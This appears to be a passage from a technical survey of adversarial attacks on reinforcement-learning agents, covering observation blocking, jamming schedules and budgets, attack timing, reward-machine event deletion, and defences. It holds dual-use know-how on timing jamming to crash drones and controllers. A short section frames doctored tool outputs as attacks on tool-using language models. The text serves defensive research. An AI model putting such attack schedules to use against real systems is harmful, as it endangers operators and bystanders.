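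The reading attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations could be enough for this training. The attacker then alters the observations slightly to make these predictions wrong, so that the agents' observations are inconsistent with one another. The blind attacker adds a fixed pattern that shifts each agent's observations in a direction perpendicular to the shifts of the others.

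Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 simulated tasks. In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack that had also learned to imitate the agents' policy. The blind attack was much less reliable in StarCraft battles, where it barely beat random noise in three of six scenarios.

These results are good evidence that an attacker can do harm without seeing the true state or knowing the policy. They don't carry over easily to a single drone, because both attacks work by making teammates disagree. The blind attacker would also need more information in practice than it seems to. Andam and colleagues compare it to someone spoofing satellite positions without seeing the original measurements, but in their model the attacker adds an offset to the true reading. A counterfeit satellite signal replaces the reading, so a spoofer who wanted an offset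 of exactly 20 metres would have to know where the drone was. Andam and colleagues also set aside how the attacker gains the ability to alter readings, which may be the hardest part of attacking a real system.

### Tool outputs as observations

The same description applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model's action is a request to a tool, and the observation is the text that the tool returns. *EnvACE* (2026) models this as a POMDP whose observations include tool outputs and replies from users. *RLFactory* (2025), a training framework for such agents, also feeds tool results back to the model as observations.

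A request that times out is then a case of $\varnothing$, and a doctored search result is a false observation. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests tool-using agents with timeouts, malformed replies and reworded text, but models these as faults rather than an attacker's choices. It also classes a timeout as a fault in the environment's transition, not in the observation, so readers searching this literature for blocked observations may have to use another term.

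Some parts of the attack model depend on the type of observation. A limit of 24 on the change to a colour value has no obvious equivalent for text, where adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a page. Blocking observations may also harm a text agent less, since it can often repeat a failed request, while a drone three seconds from a mast keeps moving.

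## Blocking observations: which ones, when and for how long

In their 2021 survey, Huang and colleagues asked when and where an attacker should jam to do the most damage. The answer depends partly on what the agent receives in place of a blocked observation, because the policy needs some input at every step.

### What replaces a blocked observation

Suppose the drone is flying east at 15 metres a second and its last fix put it 400 metres from the launch pad. The attacker then blocks or delays the next four fixes. The table shows the distance in metres that the policy receives, depending on the software and the attack.

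| Seconds since last fix | True distance | Explicit gap | Zeros | Frozen value | Two seconds stale |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 415 | nothing | 0 | 400 | 385 |
| 2 | 430 | nothing | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 445 | nothing | 0 | 400 | 415 |
| 4 | 460 | nothing | 0 | 400 | 430 |

An explicit gap does the least damage to a policy with memory, which can work out from the drone's speed that it must be near 460 metres. With zeros, the drone appears to be on the launch pad, where the right action may be to climb. A frozen value is plausible at first, but its error grows by 15 metres every second. The stale value caused by a delay stays 30 metres off, and it is the hardest of these faults to notice because it keeps changing.

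Replacing blocked data with zeros produces black pixels in a camera image, but it is harmless in some designs. *Nash Equilibrium Between Consumer Electronic Devices and DoS Attacker* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models sensors that send only the difference between a measurement and its predicted value. If the attacker blocks that message, the receiver enters a zero, which amounts to assuming that the prediction was right. The receiver also leaves the missing sensor out when it calculates how uncertain its estimate is.

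Blocking the same steps can be harmless to one agent and make another fail, depending on how each agent replaces the missing observations. An attack model for blocking therefore has to specify the victim's replacement method, and an attacker who doesn't know that method can't calculate which observations are worth blocking.

### The attacker's decision process

At each step the attacker either blocks the observation ($d=1$) or lets it through ($d=0$). If the policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process whose state has three parts: the true state $s$, the agent's memory $m$ and the number of blocks left, $b$. For an agent that repeats its last fix, $m$ is simply that fix. The most harm the attacker can do from this point on is

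$$W(s,m,b)=\max_{d\in\{0,1\},\;d\le b}\Big[-r(s,a_d)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_d)\,W(s',m_d,b-d)\Big].$$

Here $m_d$ is the agent's memory after it receives the observation or the gap, and $a_d$ is the action it then takes.

The state has to include the remaining budget because the budget affects the attacker's best choice. Suppose blocking a fix now would reduce the drone's return by 20, and there is a 50% chance of a later opportunity to reduce it by 100. An attacker with one block left should wait, since the later opportunity is worth 50 on average. With two blocks left, it should use one now and keep the other.

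Including the attacker's remaining budget in the state adds little computation. A budget of five blocks has six possible levels, so it multiplies the number of states by six. Including the agent's memory adds far more. If the drone can be in 1,000 places and reuses its last position fix when an observation is blocked, there are a million combinations of true and remembered position. A recurrent network's memory is a long list of continuous numbers, so a table could not cover all its possible values.

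### Losses in a row

The clearest results on how long to block come from research on estimating a system's state. Take a system with a single number as its state:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

where $x$ is the deviation from a target, $u$ is the agent's correction and $w$ is random noise with variance 1. Left alone, a deviation grows by 20% per step. An observation that arrives gives $x$ exactly. When observations are missing, the agent predicts $x$ from the last one and its own corrections. After $k$ losses in a row, the variance of its prediction error is

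$$p_k=1.44\,p_{k-1}+1,\qquad p_0=0,$$

since the old error grows by a factor of 1.2, its variance grows by $1.2^2=1.44$, and the noise adds 1.

Four isolated losses each add a variance of 1, for a total of 4. Two pairs of losses add $2(1+2.44)=6.88$, and four losses in a row add $1+2.44+4.51+7.50=15.45$. The attacker blocks four observations in each case, but blocking them in a row adds almost four times as much variance as blocking them in isolation.

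The advantage of grouping the blocks depends on the system. If deviations neither grow nor shrink by themselves, the factor of 1.2 becomes 1 and four losses in a row add 10. If deviations halve at every step, four losses in a row add only 4.89, so grouping hardly helps.

An attacker with several targets can use the same calculation to choose between them. *Optimal DoS attack scheduling against multi-systems remote state estimation* (Zhang, Fan and Fu, 2025) studies several unstable systems that each report over their own radio channel, and an attacker who can jam only some of the channels at a time. Suppose there are two copies of the system above, and the first has missed three observations while the second has missed none. Blocking the first again raises its error variance to 7.50, while blocking the second raises its variance to 1. A delivered observation would have reset either variance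 to zero, so in the short run the attacker causes more error by continuing to jam the first system.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attacker's state is the time since each system last got a message through. They prove that a fixed rule based on these times is optimal for raising the long-run average error, and train a neural network to approximate it. Jamming makes a loss more likely but doesn't guarantee one. There is no total budget, so the attacker never has a reason to save a block for later. The attacker also knows the systems' equations and learns whether each message arrived. They call this assumption "overly absolute and unrealistic", but defend it by arguing that a system's safety shouldn't depend on secrecy.

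### Why an arrival rate is not enough

When losses are random, there is a minimum share of observations that must arrive. In the system above, let each observation arrive with probability $\lambda$. The average error variance $\bar p$ then follows

$$\bar p_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,(1.44\,\bar p_t+1).$$

The average error variance settles at a finite value only if $1.44(1-\lambda)<1$, so $\lambda$, the fraction of observations that arrive, must exceed $1-1/1.44=0.306$. With 70% of observations arriving, the average error variance is 0.53. With 31% it is about 108, and with 30% it grows without limit. Sinopoli and colleagues published this threshold in 2004, along with bounds for systems with more than one dimension.

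We can infer little about an attacker from this threshold, because an attacker can choose which observations go missing. The agent loses 30% of its observations in every row of the next table.

| How the agent loses 30% of its observations | Average error variance |
|---|---:|
| 12 isolated losses in every 40 steps | 0.30 |
| At random | 0.53 |
| Three runs of four in every 40 steps | 1.16 |
| One run of 12 in every 40 steps | 13.9 |

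An attacker who blocks 12 consecutive observations in every 240 steps removes 5% of them. This raises the average error variance to 2.3, more than four times the average when 30% of observations are lost at random. For any blocked share above zero, the attacker can make the average as high as they like by blocking longer runs less often.

De Persis and Tesi (2015) addressed this by limiting both how often an attack starts and how long it lasts. As Gao, Jiang and Chai (2024), in *Resilient control under denial-of-service and uncertainty*, write them, the limits for every interval from $t_a$ to $t_b$ are

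$$n(t_a,t_b)\le\eta+\frac{t_b-t_a}{\tau_D},\qquad |\Pi_D(t_a,t_b)|\le\kappa+\frac{t_b-t_a}{T}.$$

The first limit caps $n$, the number of times blocking starts, and the second caps $|\Pi_D|$, the total time blocked. In the long run the attacker can block at most a share $1/T$ of the time, though $\kappa$ allows bursts above that share. Because the second limit applies to every interval, no single outage can last longer than $\kappa/(1-1/T)$. With a long-run share of 30% and $\kappa=2.8$ steps, the longest possible outage is four steps, which rules out the last row of the table.

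The limit on frequency is needed because communication happens at particular moments. If the drone receives one position fix a second, in a message lasting a millisecond, a jammer who transmits only during those messages is active for 0.1% of the time and blocks every fix.

Within such limits, one can prove that a system remains stable. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% in a blocked step and halves in an open one. One open step undoes nearly four blocked ones, so deviations stay bounded if the long-run share of blocked steps is below 79% and bursts are also limited. A bounded deviation can still be unsafe. For example, a drone that never strays more than 30 metres from its route can hit a mast 20 metres away.

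Gao and colleagues use the limits to learn a controller that tolerates a given amount of blocking, but the limits also make a better attack budget than a simple cap on the share of steps blocked. However, they don't account for the consequences of an outage, so four blocked steps over an open field count the same as four beside the mast.

### How many blocked steps cause a crash

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) study how little jamming is needed to crash a controlled system in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*. Some of their controllers are self-triggered, meaning they set both a command and how long to wait before the next one. The attacker chooses how long to jam.

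They measure danger by a number $V$ that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. The system starts at $V_0$ and crashes at $V_{\text{crit}}$. Their bound uses $G_1$, the largest factor by which the distance, or $\sqrt V$, can grow in one blocked tick. After $N$ blocked ticks $V$ can be at most $V_0G_1^{2N}$, so a crash needs at least

$$N^\star=\left\lceil\frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G_1}\right\rceil$$

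ticks, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, a deviation of 1 that grows by 20% per tick needs 13 ticks to pass 10. Ticks in which a command gets through can't help the attacker in this calculation, because a working controller reduces $V$.

To test the bound, Haroon and colleagues jammed a standard controller in one unbroken block from the start of each run. They lengthened the block until at least 95 of 100 runs ended in a crash.

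| Simulated system | Growth factor $G_1$ | Predicted minimum (ticks) | Measured (ticks) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 1.22 | 9 | 30 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 1.23 | 3 | 30 |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 1.26 | 5 | over 80 |

A tick is 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.04 seconds for the others. The quadrotor had crashed in only 91% of runs at 80 ticks, where the test stopped.

These results are consistent with the bound, but they show that it is a poor estimate of how much jamming an attack needs. The bound assumes that the system always moves in the direction in which deviations grow fastest, but most runs don't start that way. It is also a weaker safety guarantee than it looks, because the proof uses a simplified linear model and assumes that the command in force during the jam is neutral. A real jam could freeze a command that pushes the system towards a crash. The table's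 predictions also use a $V_0$ averaged over starting positions, so a run that starts closer to the edge could need fewer ticks.

Haroon and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. It observes the full state and is rewarded for raising $V$ and for causing a crash, but penalised for time spent jamming. They tested it on the same three systems, each with one standard controller and three learned ones, and it crashed all 12 combinations in every test run. Two simpler attackers were less reliable. One jammed in regular bursts and crashed the standard pendulum controller in only 3% of runs. The other jammed whenever it predicted that $V$ would rise over the next tick, and it failed to crash the standard quadrotor controller in 42% of runs.

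Good timing made the greatest difference against that quadrotor controller. The learned attacker needed 0.76 seconds of jamming on average, compared with about two seconds for either simple attacker in the runs where they succeeded. It usually split its jamming into more than one block, whereas in the scalar system grouping is always best. Haroon and colleagues cite earlier proofs that consecutive blocking is optimal for periodic linear controllers, and they extend this result to self-triggered controllers, but only for the upper bound on $V$. The quadrotor can fail by tilting too far, drifting sideways or leaving its height range, and an attacker can exploit how these interact.

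The learned attacker did not always use the least jamming. Against two of the learned quadrotor controllers, regular bursts needed only about half as much. On the pendulum, jamming whenever $V$ was about to rise needed slightly less. The claim that the learned attacker "crashed every defender" is therefore about reliability, and the minimum jamming needed is still unknown.

### Blocked commands and blocked observations

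Haroon and colleagues study an attacker that blocks control commands sent to the motors, not observations sent to the policy. During a jam, the motors repeat the last command they received.

Blocking observations has the same effect if the software repeats the last observation, the policy uses no other input, and the policy always gives the same command for the same input. The agent then repeats the same command until a new observation arrives. Haroon and colleagues' results apply directly to such an agent, apart from small differences in when each update takes effect.

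The equivalence between blocking observations and blocking commands fails for an agent with memory, which can give a new command even when its latest input is missing. It also fails if a second sensor still works, or if the software fills gaps with zeros. An agent that can detect a gap can always repeat its last command, so its best possible result under blocked observations is at least as good as under blocked commands on the same schedule. A badly designed agent can do worse, because a false zero may trigger a command more harmful than the old one.

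### Timing by the policy's preferences

Researchers who attack game-playing agents have approached timing from the policy's side. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that there is no point in attacking when the agent's choice hardly matters. In the video game Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. They measure how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

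$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s),$$

and attack only when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. If the agent computes Q-values, they first convert these into probabilities with the softmax formula, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities.

The rule simplifies a harder problem, which Lin and colleagues first write as choosing both the steps to attack and the changes to make, with a cap on the number of steps. That problem is too hard to solve, so they replace the cap with the threshold $\beta$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer attacks. In five Atari games, attacking about 25% of steps on average lowered the score as much as attacking every step. They didn't compare their rule with attacking a random 25% of steps, so this result alone doesn't show how much the timing of the attacks mattered.

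The rule can also select states where the policy strongly prefers one action but the choice matters little. A policy that always picks the same action in the same state has $c=1$ everywhere. In the drone example, a wrong turn lowers the return by 2 over the open field and by 158 beside the mast. With two actions and Lin and colleagues' softmax setting, these differences in Q-value give $c=0.76$ and $c=1.00$, so a threshold below 0.76 would lead to attacks in both places.

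Lin and colleagues alter observations, and their rule needs a further change before it suits blocking. Their attacker can push the agent towards its worst action. A jammer can't choose the action, which depends on how the agent fills the gap. If $a_\varnothing$ is the action the agent takes without the observation, a single block costs it

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))-Q^\pi(s,a_\varnothing).$$

Suppose the drone is passing the mast on a safe straight course, and its software repeats the last fix when an observation is blocked. Turning would be disastrous, so $c$ is high, but blocking does no harm because the drone carries on straight. If the mast is dead ahead instead and the drone is about to turn, $c$ is just as high, but the frozen fix keeps it flying into the mast. Blocking is therefore worthwhile against this agent when it is about to change its action and failing to do so would cause serious harm.

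*Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to timed blocking. In one of its three types of attack, the attacker replaces the agent's whole observation with zeros, which makes the paper one of the few works on blocked observations from before the 2021 survey. Yang, Qi and colleagues also compare timing rules with random timing, which Lin and colleagues did not do.

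In a simulated robot-arm task, one agent scored 30.2 without an attack and 22.8 with attacks at random times. Lin and colleagues' rule lowered the score to 5.2, and a modified rule by Yang and colleagues, which also uses the policy's Q-values, lowered it to 4.2. A third attacker, which learned its timing from states and rewards without access to the policy, lowered it to 6.4. The order was similar in a navigation game, where the agent scored 12.1 without an attack, 10.8 with random timing, and between 3.2 and 7.4 with the other attacks.

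These large differences are the best evidence here that timing matters for attacks on a learned policy's inputs. They don't isolate the effect of timed blocking, because Yang and colleagues average each score over zeros, random noise and deliberately misleading noise. The team also limits the random attack to 40 steps per episode but doesn't report how many steps the other rules attacked, so some of the gap could come from those rules attacking more often.

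A fair test would give every attacker the same number of blocks and include one who picks steps at random, because a carefully designed attack may do little better than a random one. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) found in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that carefully designed changes to observations often lowered an agent's score only slightly more than random noise did. That finding concerns the content of an attack, but until someone tests timing, it is also doubtful that choosing steps carefully does much more harm than choosing them at random.

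Zhao and colleagues also show that an attacker who only watches the agent play can train a network to predict its next ten actions. The predictions were right more than 80% of the time in three games. A jammer could use them to find the moments when an agent is about to change its action, although this attacker still needs to see what the agent observes.

A timing rule is usually a function that takes the current observation and returns true or false, as in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022). Such a rule can't take account of how many blocks are left or how long the agent has already gone without an observation. In the scalar system, the fourth loss in a row does 7.5 times as much harm as the first, but this rule would treat them alike.

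### Hiding events from a reward machine

Some agents keep track of a task with a reward machine, a small diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. A separate program, the labelling function, detects these events and reports them. The policy chooses actions based on the current observation and the current stage, so the machine serves as its memory.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis (Nodari, 2023), proposes "blinding" agents that use reward machines by deleting events from the labelling function's reports. At each step, the attacker can delete some or all of the reported events but can't add any. This seems feasible where the labelling function runs on a separate server, because its reports then have to cross a network.

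One of Nodari's test tasks has three rooms joined by a hallway. The agent has to press a button in one room, which makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and then find the cookie and eat it. It sees only the room it is in. If the attacker deletes the event "button pressed", the machine stays at its first stage and the agent acts as though there were no cookie. Pressing the button again removes the cookie and creates a new one, so an attacker who deletes the event every time could keep the agent from making progress.

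A deleted event can have a longer-lasting effect than a missed position fix. In the scalar system, the next exact reading resets the error to zero, but a reward machine that misses an event stays at the wrong stage until another event moves it on. The button can be pressed again, but an agent might never recover from missing an event that happens only once.

The agent also can't tell that an event has been blocked. If the attacker removes "button pressed" from a report, the agent receives the same report as when nobody has pressed the button. Blocking an event therefore works like a false observation, even though the attacker has only removed information.

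Nodari's attacker first watches several reports to choose a target. It prefers events that occur in most episodes, because an attacker waiting for a rare event may never get to act. It breaks ties by preferring events that occur early, then those that occur seldom. The attacker can then delete every instance of the target, only the first unbroken run, or one run chosen at random. Deleting every instance hides the most but gives the victim more chances to notice.

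A better-informed attacker also sees the machine's current stage and deletes an event only when it would move the machine to another stage. This should cause the same confusion with fewer deletions. An attacker can also remove a single event and leave the rest of the report unchanged, because the test environments report the agent's room number at every step and an empty report would stand out.

Nodari tested these attacks on trained agents in three small grid worlds, and developed the more selective versions because random deletion looked promising. Nodari warns in the thesis that the tasks are probably too simple and too similar to represent real uses. The results are best read as showing that deleting a few symbols can mislead an agent's memory, and they give little indication of how often this would work elsewhere.

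### Memory, limited sight and single sensors

None of these works provides a theory of when to block observations from a policy with learned memory. The results on consecutive losses rely on a known model, in which each loss increases the error by a known amount and a delivered observation undoes the damage. A recurrent network has no such formula. Its internal summary could stay accurate through a long blackout or become wrong after a short one, and could stay wrong after observations return. Zhao and colleagues found that a change to the current observation can alter an action several steps later, so a rule based only on the present step will miss some of the harm.

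Memory can also help the agent, because it may let the agent work out the attacker's rule from the pattern of gaps. To prevent this, the attacker would have to use some blocks at unimportant moments. How many it needs depends on how much the agent has worked out, which makes the problem a game between the two. Chen and colleagues use beliefs to analyse a game of this kind in which one side has less information than the other, but their victim is a state estimator with no learned policy.

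Attackers who can't see the state have been tested in some experiments, but there is little theory about them. Haroon and colleagues retrained their attacker with noisy readings or without information about speed, and tested it against one learned quadrotor controller. It still caused a crash in every run, and needed between 0.47 and 0.68 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.65 seconds when it had full information. It mostly needed less jamming with noise than without, which suggests that differences between training runs mattered more than the quality of its information.

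The 100% crash rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because regular bursts, which use no observations, crashed the same controller every time with 0.92 seconds of jamming. Seeing the state somewhat reduced the jamming time here but wasn't needed for success. The standard quadrotor controller would have been a more informative test, because the simple attackers struggled against it. Even an attacker with a poor view had thousands of practice runs against a copy of its victim, and a real attacker might find those harder to get than a radio.

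Blocking only some of an agent's sensors raises a further problem, because the others may provide the same information. Suppose the agent's prediction has an error variance of 7.5, and two sensors measure the same quantity with a noise variance of 1 each. Using both readings reduces the error variance to 0.47, and using one reduces it to 0.88. Blocking one sensor therefore increases the error variance by only 0.41, while blocking the second as well increases it by another 6.62. An attacker who evaluated each sensor separately would conclude that neither was worth blocking.

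Chen and colleagues' model captures this effect for state estimation. Each device has its own channel, the attacker incurs a penalty for every channel it jams, and a device can accept a penalty to use a protected channel instead. With $n$ sensors there are $2^n$ combinations to consider at every step, or 1,024 for ten sensors. Applying the idea to a learned policy would also require knowing how the policy reacts to each combination of missing inputs. Yang and colleagues replace the whole observation with zeros, while Nodari's deletion of single events comes closest, among these works, to blocking only part of what a reinforcement-learning agent receives.

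## Acting when observations are late or missing

An agent can cope with gaps in its observations by remembering the actions it has taken since its last observation, by predicting the missing observations, or by training with gaps. It can also switch to a simple rule, such as stopping. Researchers developed most of these methods to handle faults and tested them on random losses. An attacker can instead choose the losses that most harm a particular method.

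### Adding past actions to the state

Suppose every position fix reaches the drone five seconds late. The fix alone is a poor guide to where the drone is now, but the drone also knows the five headings it has chosen since then. A designer can combine the two into one enlarged state. For a delay of $d$ steps, it is

$$\tau_t=(s_{t-d},\,a_{t-d},\,\ldots,\,a_{t-1}).$$

The enlarged state $\tau_t$ has the Markov property. At the next step, the oldest action drops out, the newest one joins the list, and the state $s_{t-d+1}$ arrives. That state depends only on $s_{t-d}$ and $a_{t-d}$, which are both in $\tau_t$. Any standard algorithm can therefore learn a policy that acts on $\tau_t$.

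The drawback is the number of enlarged states, which is $S\times A^d$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and a delay of $d$ steps. With 100 states and 4 actions, a delay of 5 steps gives $100\times4^5=102{,}400$ enlarged states, and a delay of 10 steps gives about 105 million. If the delay can vary between zero and five steps, the number is at least 136,500.

Even the best policy for the enlarged state may do worse than a policy with no delay. If the outcome of every action is certain, the agent loses nothing, because it can calculate the current state exactly. Otherwise the loss depends on the length of the delay and can appear abruptly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent can earn a reward only once, at step $d+1$, and has to know the initial state to be sure of earning it. With a delay of $d$ steps,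 the information arrives just in time and the agent loses nothing. If the delay is one step longer, the agent has to guess and loses half the reward on average.

An attacker can therefore succeed by adding a very short delay if the agent has no time to spare. The drone near the mast might manage with a position fix that is two seconds old but crash with one that is three seconds old.

Chen and colleagues also report simulations in which longer delays led to larger losses, but these are weak evidence. The agent moves along a row of 20 cells and earns rewards in the middle two. One action always tends to move it towards the middle and all the others away from it, so an agent with no observations could do as well as one with perfect observations by always taking that action. The reported losses may come from the random actions that precede each run.

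State augmentation also requires the agent to know how old each observation is. Suppose the drone is set up for a five-second delay and its position fixes carry no timestamps. If an attacker lengthens the delay to seven seconds, the drone will add five seconds of movement to a seven-second-old position. If it is flying straight at 15 metres a second, its estimate will be 30 metres off. With timestamps the drone would at least detect the change, but a table built for delays of up to five steps has no entry for seven.

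### What the learning guarantees assume

A table with 102,400 entries seems to need far more experience than one with 100. Chen and colleagues proved that it needn't. They measure learning by regret, the total return that the agent gives up over $K$ episodes because it has not yet found the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{\pi}-V^{\pi_k}\Big].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy in episode $k$, and $\Pi$ contains only policies that act on the same late or incomplete observations. The next table gives the bounds for episodes of $H$ steps, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as $K$ grows.

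| Kind of loss | Bound on regret | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delays of fewer than $D$ steps | $\min(H,D)^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | Observations arrive in order, and delays may depend on the state and action |
| Permanent random loss | $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ | Losses are independent of each other and of the state, at a known rate |
| Rare permanent loss | $H^4\sqrt{SAK}$ | As above, but the rate can be unknown and must be below $1/A$ |

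All three bounds grow with the square root of $K$, so with four times as many episodes, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound on average regret per episode halves. The bounds depend on the original number of states rather than the enlarged number, because the agent can build the enlarged table from much smaller pieces. Under delay, it waits until the end of the episode, when all the late observations have arrived, and counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. For the drone with 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 state-action pairs for each step of the episode. The agent then plans with the enlarged table and adds a bonus for pairs it has seldom tried.

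The saving applies only to experience, and planning time can still grow exponentially with the delay. Chen and colleagues cite a 2007 proof that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Losing observations permanently slows learning further. In the algorithm behind the table's middle row, the agent learns from a step only if it receives the observations before and after that step. If each observation arrives with probability 0.5, the agent can use a quarter of its steps. An attacker who blocks every second observation also removes half of them, but the agent never receives two in a row, so it would learn nothing with this algorithm.

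The attacker can also select which outcomes the agent learns from. Suppose a turn near the mast goes as planned nine times in ten, and a gust pushes the drone off course the tenth time. If 30% of the outcomes from 100 turns are lost at random, about 63 normal outcomes and 7 gusts remain, so the agent still estimates the risk of a gust at about 10%. If an attacker blocks only the observations of the ten gusts, the agent sees 90 normal outcomes and estimates the risk at zero.

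The bound for delays is less restrictive because the delay may depend on the state and action. It therefore covers an attacker who delays fixes near the mast by a fixed random rule. It does not cover an attacker who changes the rule as the agent learns or saves a limited budget for later.

Low regret does not guarantee safety. If an attacker blocks every position fix, the best available policy is to fly without position data. An agent that quickly learns to do this as well as possible has low regret but may still crash.

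Research on delayed feedback addresses a different problem. As Chen and colleagues explain, the policy in that setting always acts on the current state, and only the record of the episode reaches the learning algorithm late. The 2021 survey describes work of this kind by Lancewicki and colleagues, in which an attacker sets the delay. For example, a drone might fly with up-to-date position fixes but receive its flight log a week later. Guarantees against these adversarial delays apply to how fast the agent learns, so they don't help a drone steer while someone is jamming it.

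### Predicting the current state

An agent with a good predictive model doesn't need a table entry for every sequence of actions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts Dreamer, a method in which the agent learns a world model, a neural network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how each action will change it. The adapted version, DA-Dreamer, updates the internal state with an observation if it has arrived and with the model's prediction if it hasn't. When a late observation arrives, the agent goes back to the last point before the gap and recomputes its internal state from there.

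Recomputing is necessary because a belief can lose information. Suppose the agent has to know whether a lamp has flashed an odd or an even number of times. If one report is late, each answer has a probability of one half, whatever the other reports contain. When the late report arrives, the agent has to count the other flashes again to correct its belief.

Karamzade and colleagues assume that each delay is drawn independently from the same distribution, that delays have a maximum length, and that every observation has a timestamp. They trained DA-Dreamer and three other methods on six simulated robots with delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested them with delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, and close to 10 steps. DA-Dreamer did much better when delays became shorter and only slightly worse when they became longer. Two of the other methods barely improved with shorter delays.

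DA-Dreamer's lead is less consistent than Karamzade and colleagues suggest. With delays of 0 to 20 steps in both training and testing, it had the highest average score on three of the six robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it scored 2,959, while a method without a world model scored 4,243.

The agent may not need to know the delays in advance, which is more encouraging for security. Karamzade and colleagues trained one version without delays and then tested it with delays of 0 to 10 steps. On a simulated humanoid it scored 1,809, almost the same as the 1,854 of the version trained with delays. On HalfCheetah, though, it scored only 2,642, compared with 4,985 for the version trained with delays.

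Any such method is vulnerable because it fills a gap with what usually happens. Suppose a drone's flight has 1,000 steps, with unpredictable gusts on 100 of them, and an attacker can block 100 observations. Blocking at random would hide about ten gusts. An attacker who could sense the gusts would hide all 100, and the drone's prediction would be wrong for every blocked observation. DA-Dreamer, like any agent that assumes random loss, also ignores what it might infer from a gap, so it would still predict calm air if observations disappeared only during gusts.

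### Filling gaps with several guesses

In statistics, imputation means filling in a missing value. A single guess can be misleading because the agent may treat it as fact and base the next guess on it. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) has the agent keep $K$ guesses instead, usually 5 or 10. Here $K$ is the number of guesses, not the number of episodes as before.

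At each step, the agent estimates the missing parts of the state from the parts it has received, its last action and its record of past transitions. It does this separately for each of the $K$ guesses, which gives $K$ possible histories. To act, it picks one of them at random and takes the best action for that state. To learn, it makes the usual Q-learning correction once for each guess, at $1/K$ of the normal size:

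$$Q(s^k,a)\leftarrow Q(s^k,a)+\frac{\alpha}{K}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'^{\,k},a')-Q(s^k,a)\big].$$

These corrections add up to roughly one full update when the guesses agree, but when they disagree, the correction is spread over several entries and each changes little.

Chasalow and colleagues tested this on an eight-by-eight grid with a pond, where the agent observes its two coordinates and a colour that warns of danger. Wind sometimes pushes the agent off course, and the pond floods at random. In one set of tests, each of the three readings was missing independently with the same probability. The agent did better with ten guesses than with one, and better than with simple rules such as reusing the last complete observation. The difference grew as more readings went missing. A single guess worked very badly when the probability exceeded 0.4. At 0.4, at least one reading is missing in 78%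 of steps.

The experiments also included losses that depend on the state, which are closer to what an attacker would cause. When readings were missing more often on dangerous cells, ten guesses still worked best. The result changed when fog hid half the readings in one corner and none elsewhere. An agent that treated "missing" as one more possible value then did at least as well as the agent that made several guesses and also learned from them, because a missing reading meant that the agent was in the fog. The guessing agent had seldom observed that corner, so it tended to place itself elsewhere, and learning from those guesses reinforced the mistake.

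Learning what missing readings indicate helps an agent only while they keep indicating the same thing. If the agent has learned to associate them with the foggy corner, a jammer anywhere else on the grid can mislead it. The jammer only blocks readings, but the agent reacts as if it had received a false position. An agent that guesses the missing readings would be less vulnerable to this attack but would handle real fog less well.

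An attacker could also exploit how the agent updates its record of transitions. In the more cautious version, the agent learns only from pairs of consecutive states with no missing readings. An attacker who blocks the colour at every second step removes one reading in six and leaves no complete pairs. Random loss at the same rate would leave about a third of the pairs complete.

Chasalow and colleagues call their results preliminary. They averaged over only five trials and reported each method at its best settings, which an operator facing an unknown attacker couldn't choose in advance.

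### Practising with missing observations

Designers can also remove observations during training so that the policy learns to act without them. Noronha and Liang (2025) do this for simulated robot arms in *MEMBOT*. A memory network summarises past observations, and a separate policy acts on the summary. They first train the memory network on expert demonstrations with some observations removed at random, so that its summary can be used to predict the expert's next action and reconstruct the true observation. They then adapt the memory network and policy to each task by reinforcement learning.

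Noronha and Liang report that their agent keeps 65–80% of its best performance when half the observations are missing, while simpler agents fall to 10–30%. They criticise earlier work for not modelling outages that last several steps, but in their own model each observation has a fixed probability of arriving. If half the observations are lost independently, the chance that a given ten-step stretch contains no observations is about 1 in 1,000. The agent's memory is therefore trained very little on long outages, which an attacker allowed to block half the observations could easily cause.

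Missing observations also reach the memory as zeros, without a separate flag. A network can probably learn that a list of 39 zeros means "nothing received". It would be harder for it to recognise when only some sensors had failed, because zero can be a valid reading.

### The causal inference Q-network

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, go further and tell the agent during training which of its observations are bad. Chao-Han Huck Yang had also led the 2020 work on timing attacks. In their model, the agent receives

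$$x'_t=i_t\,\mathcal I(x_t)+(1-i_t)\,x_t,$$

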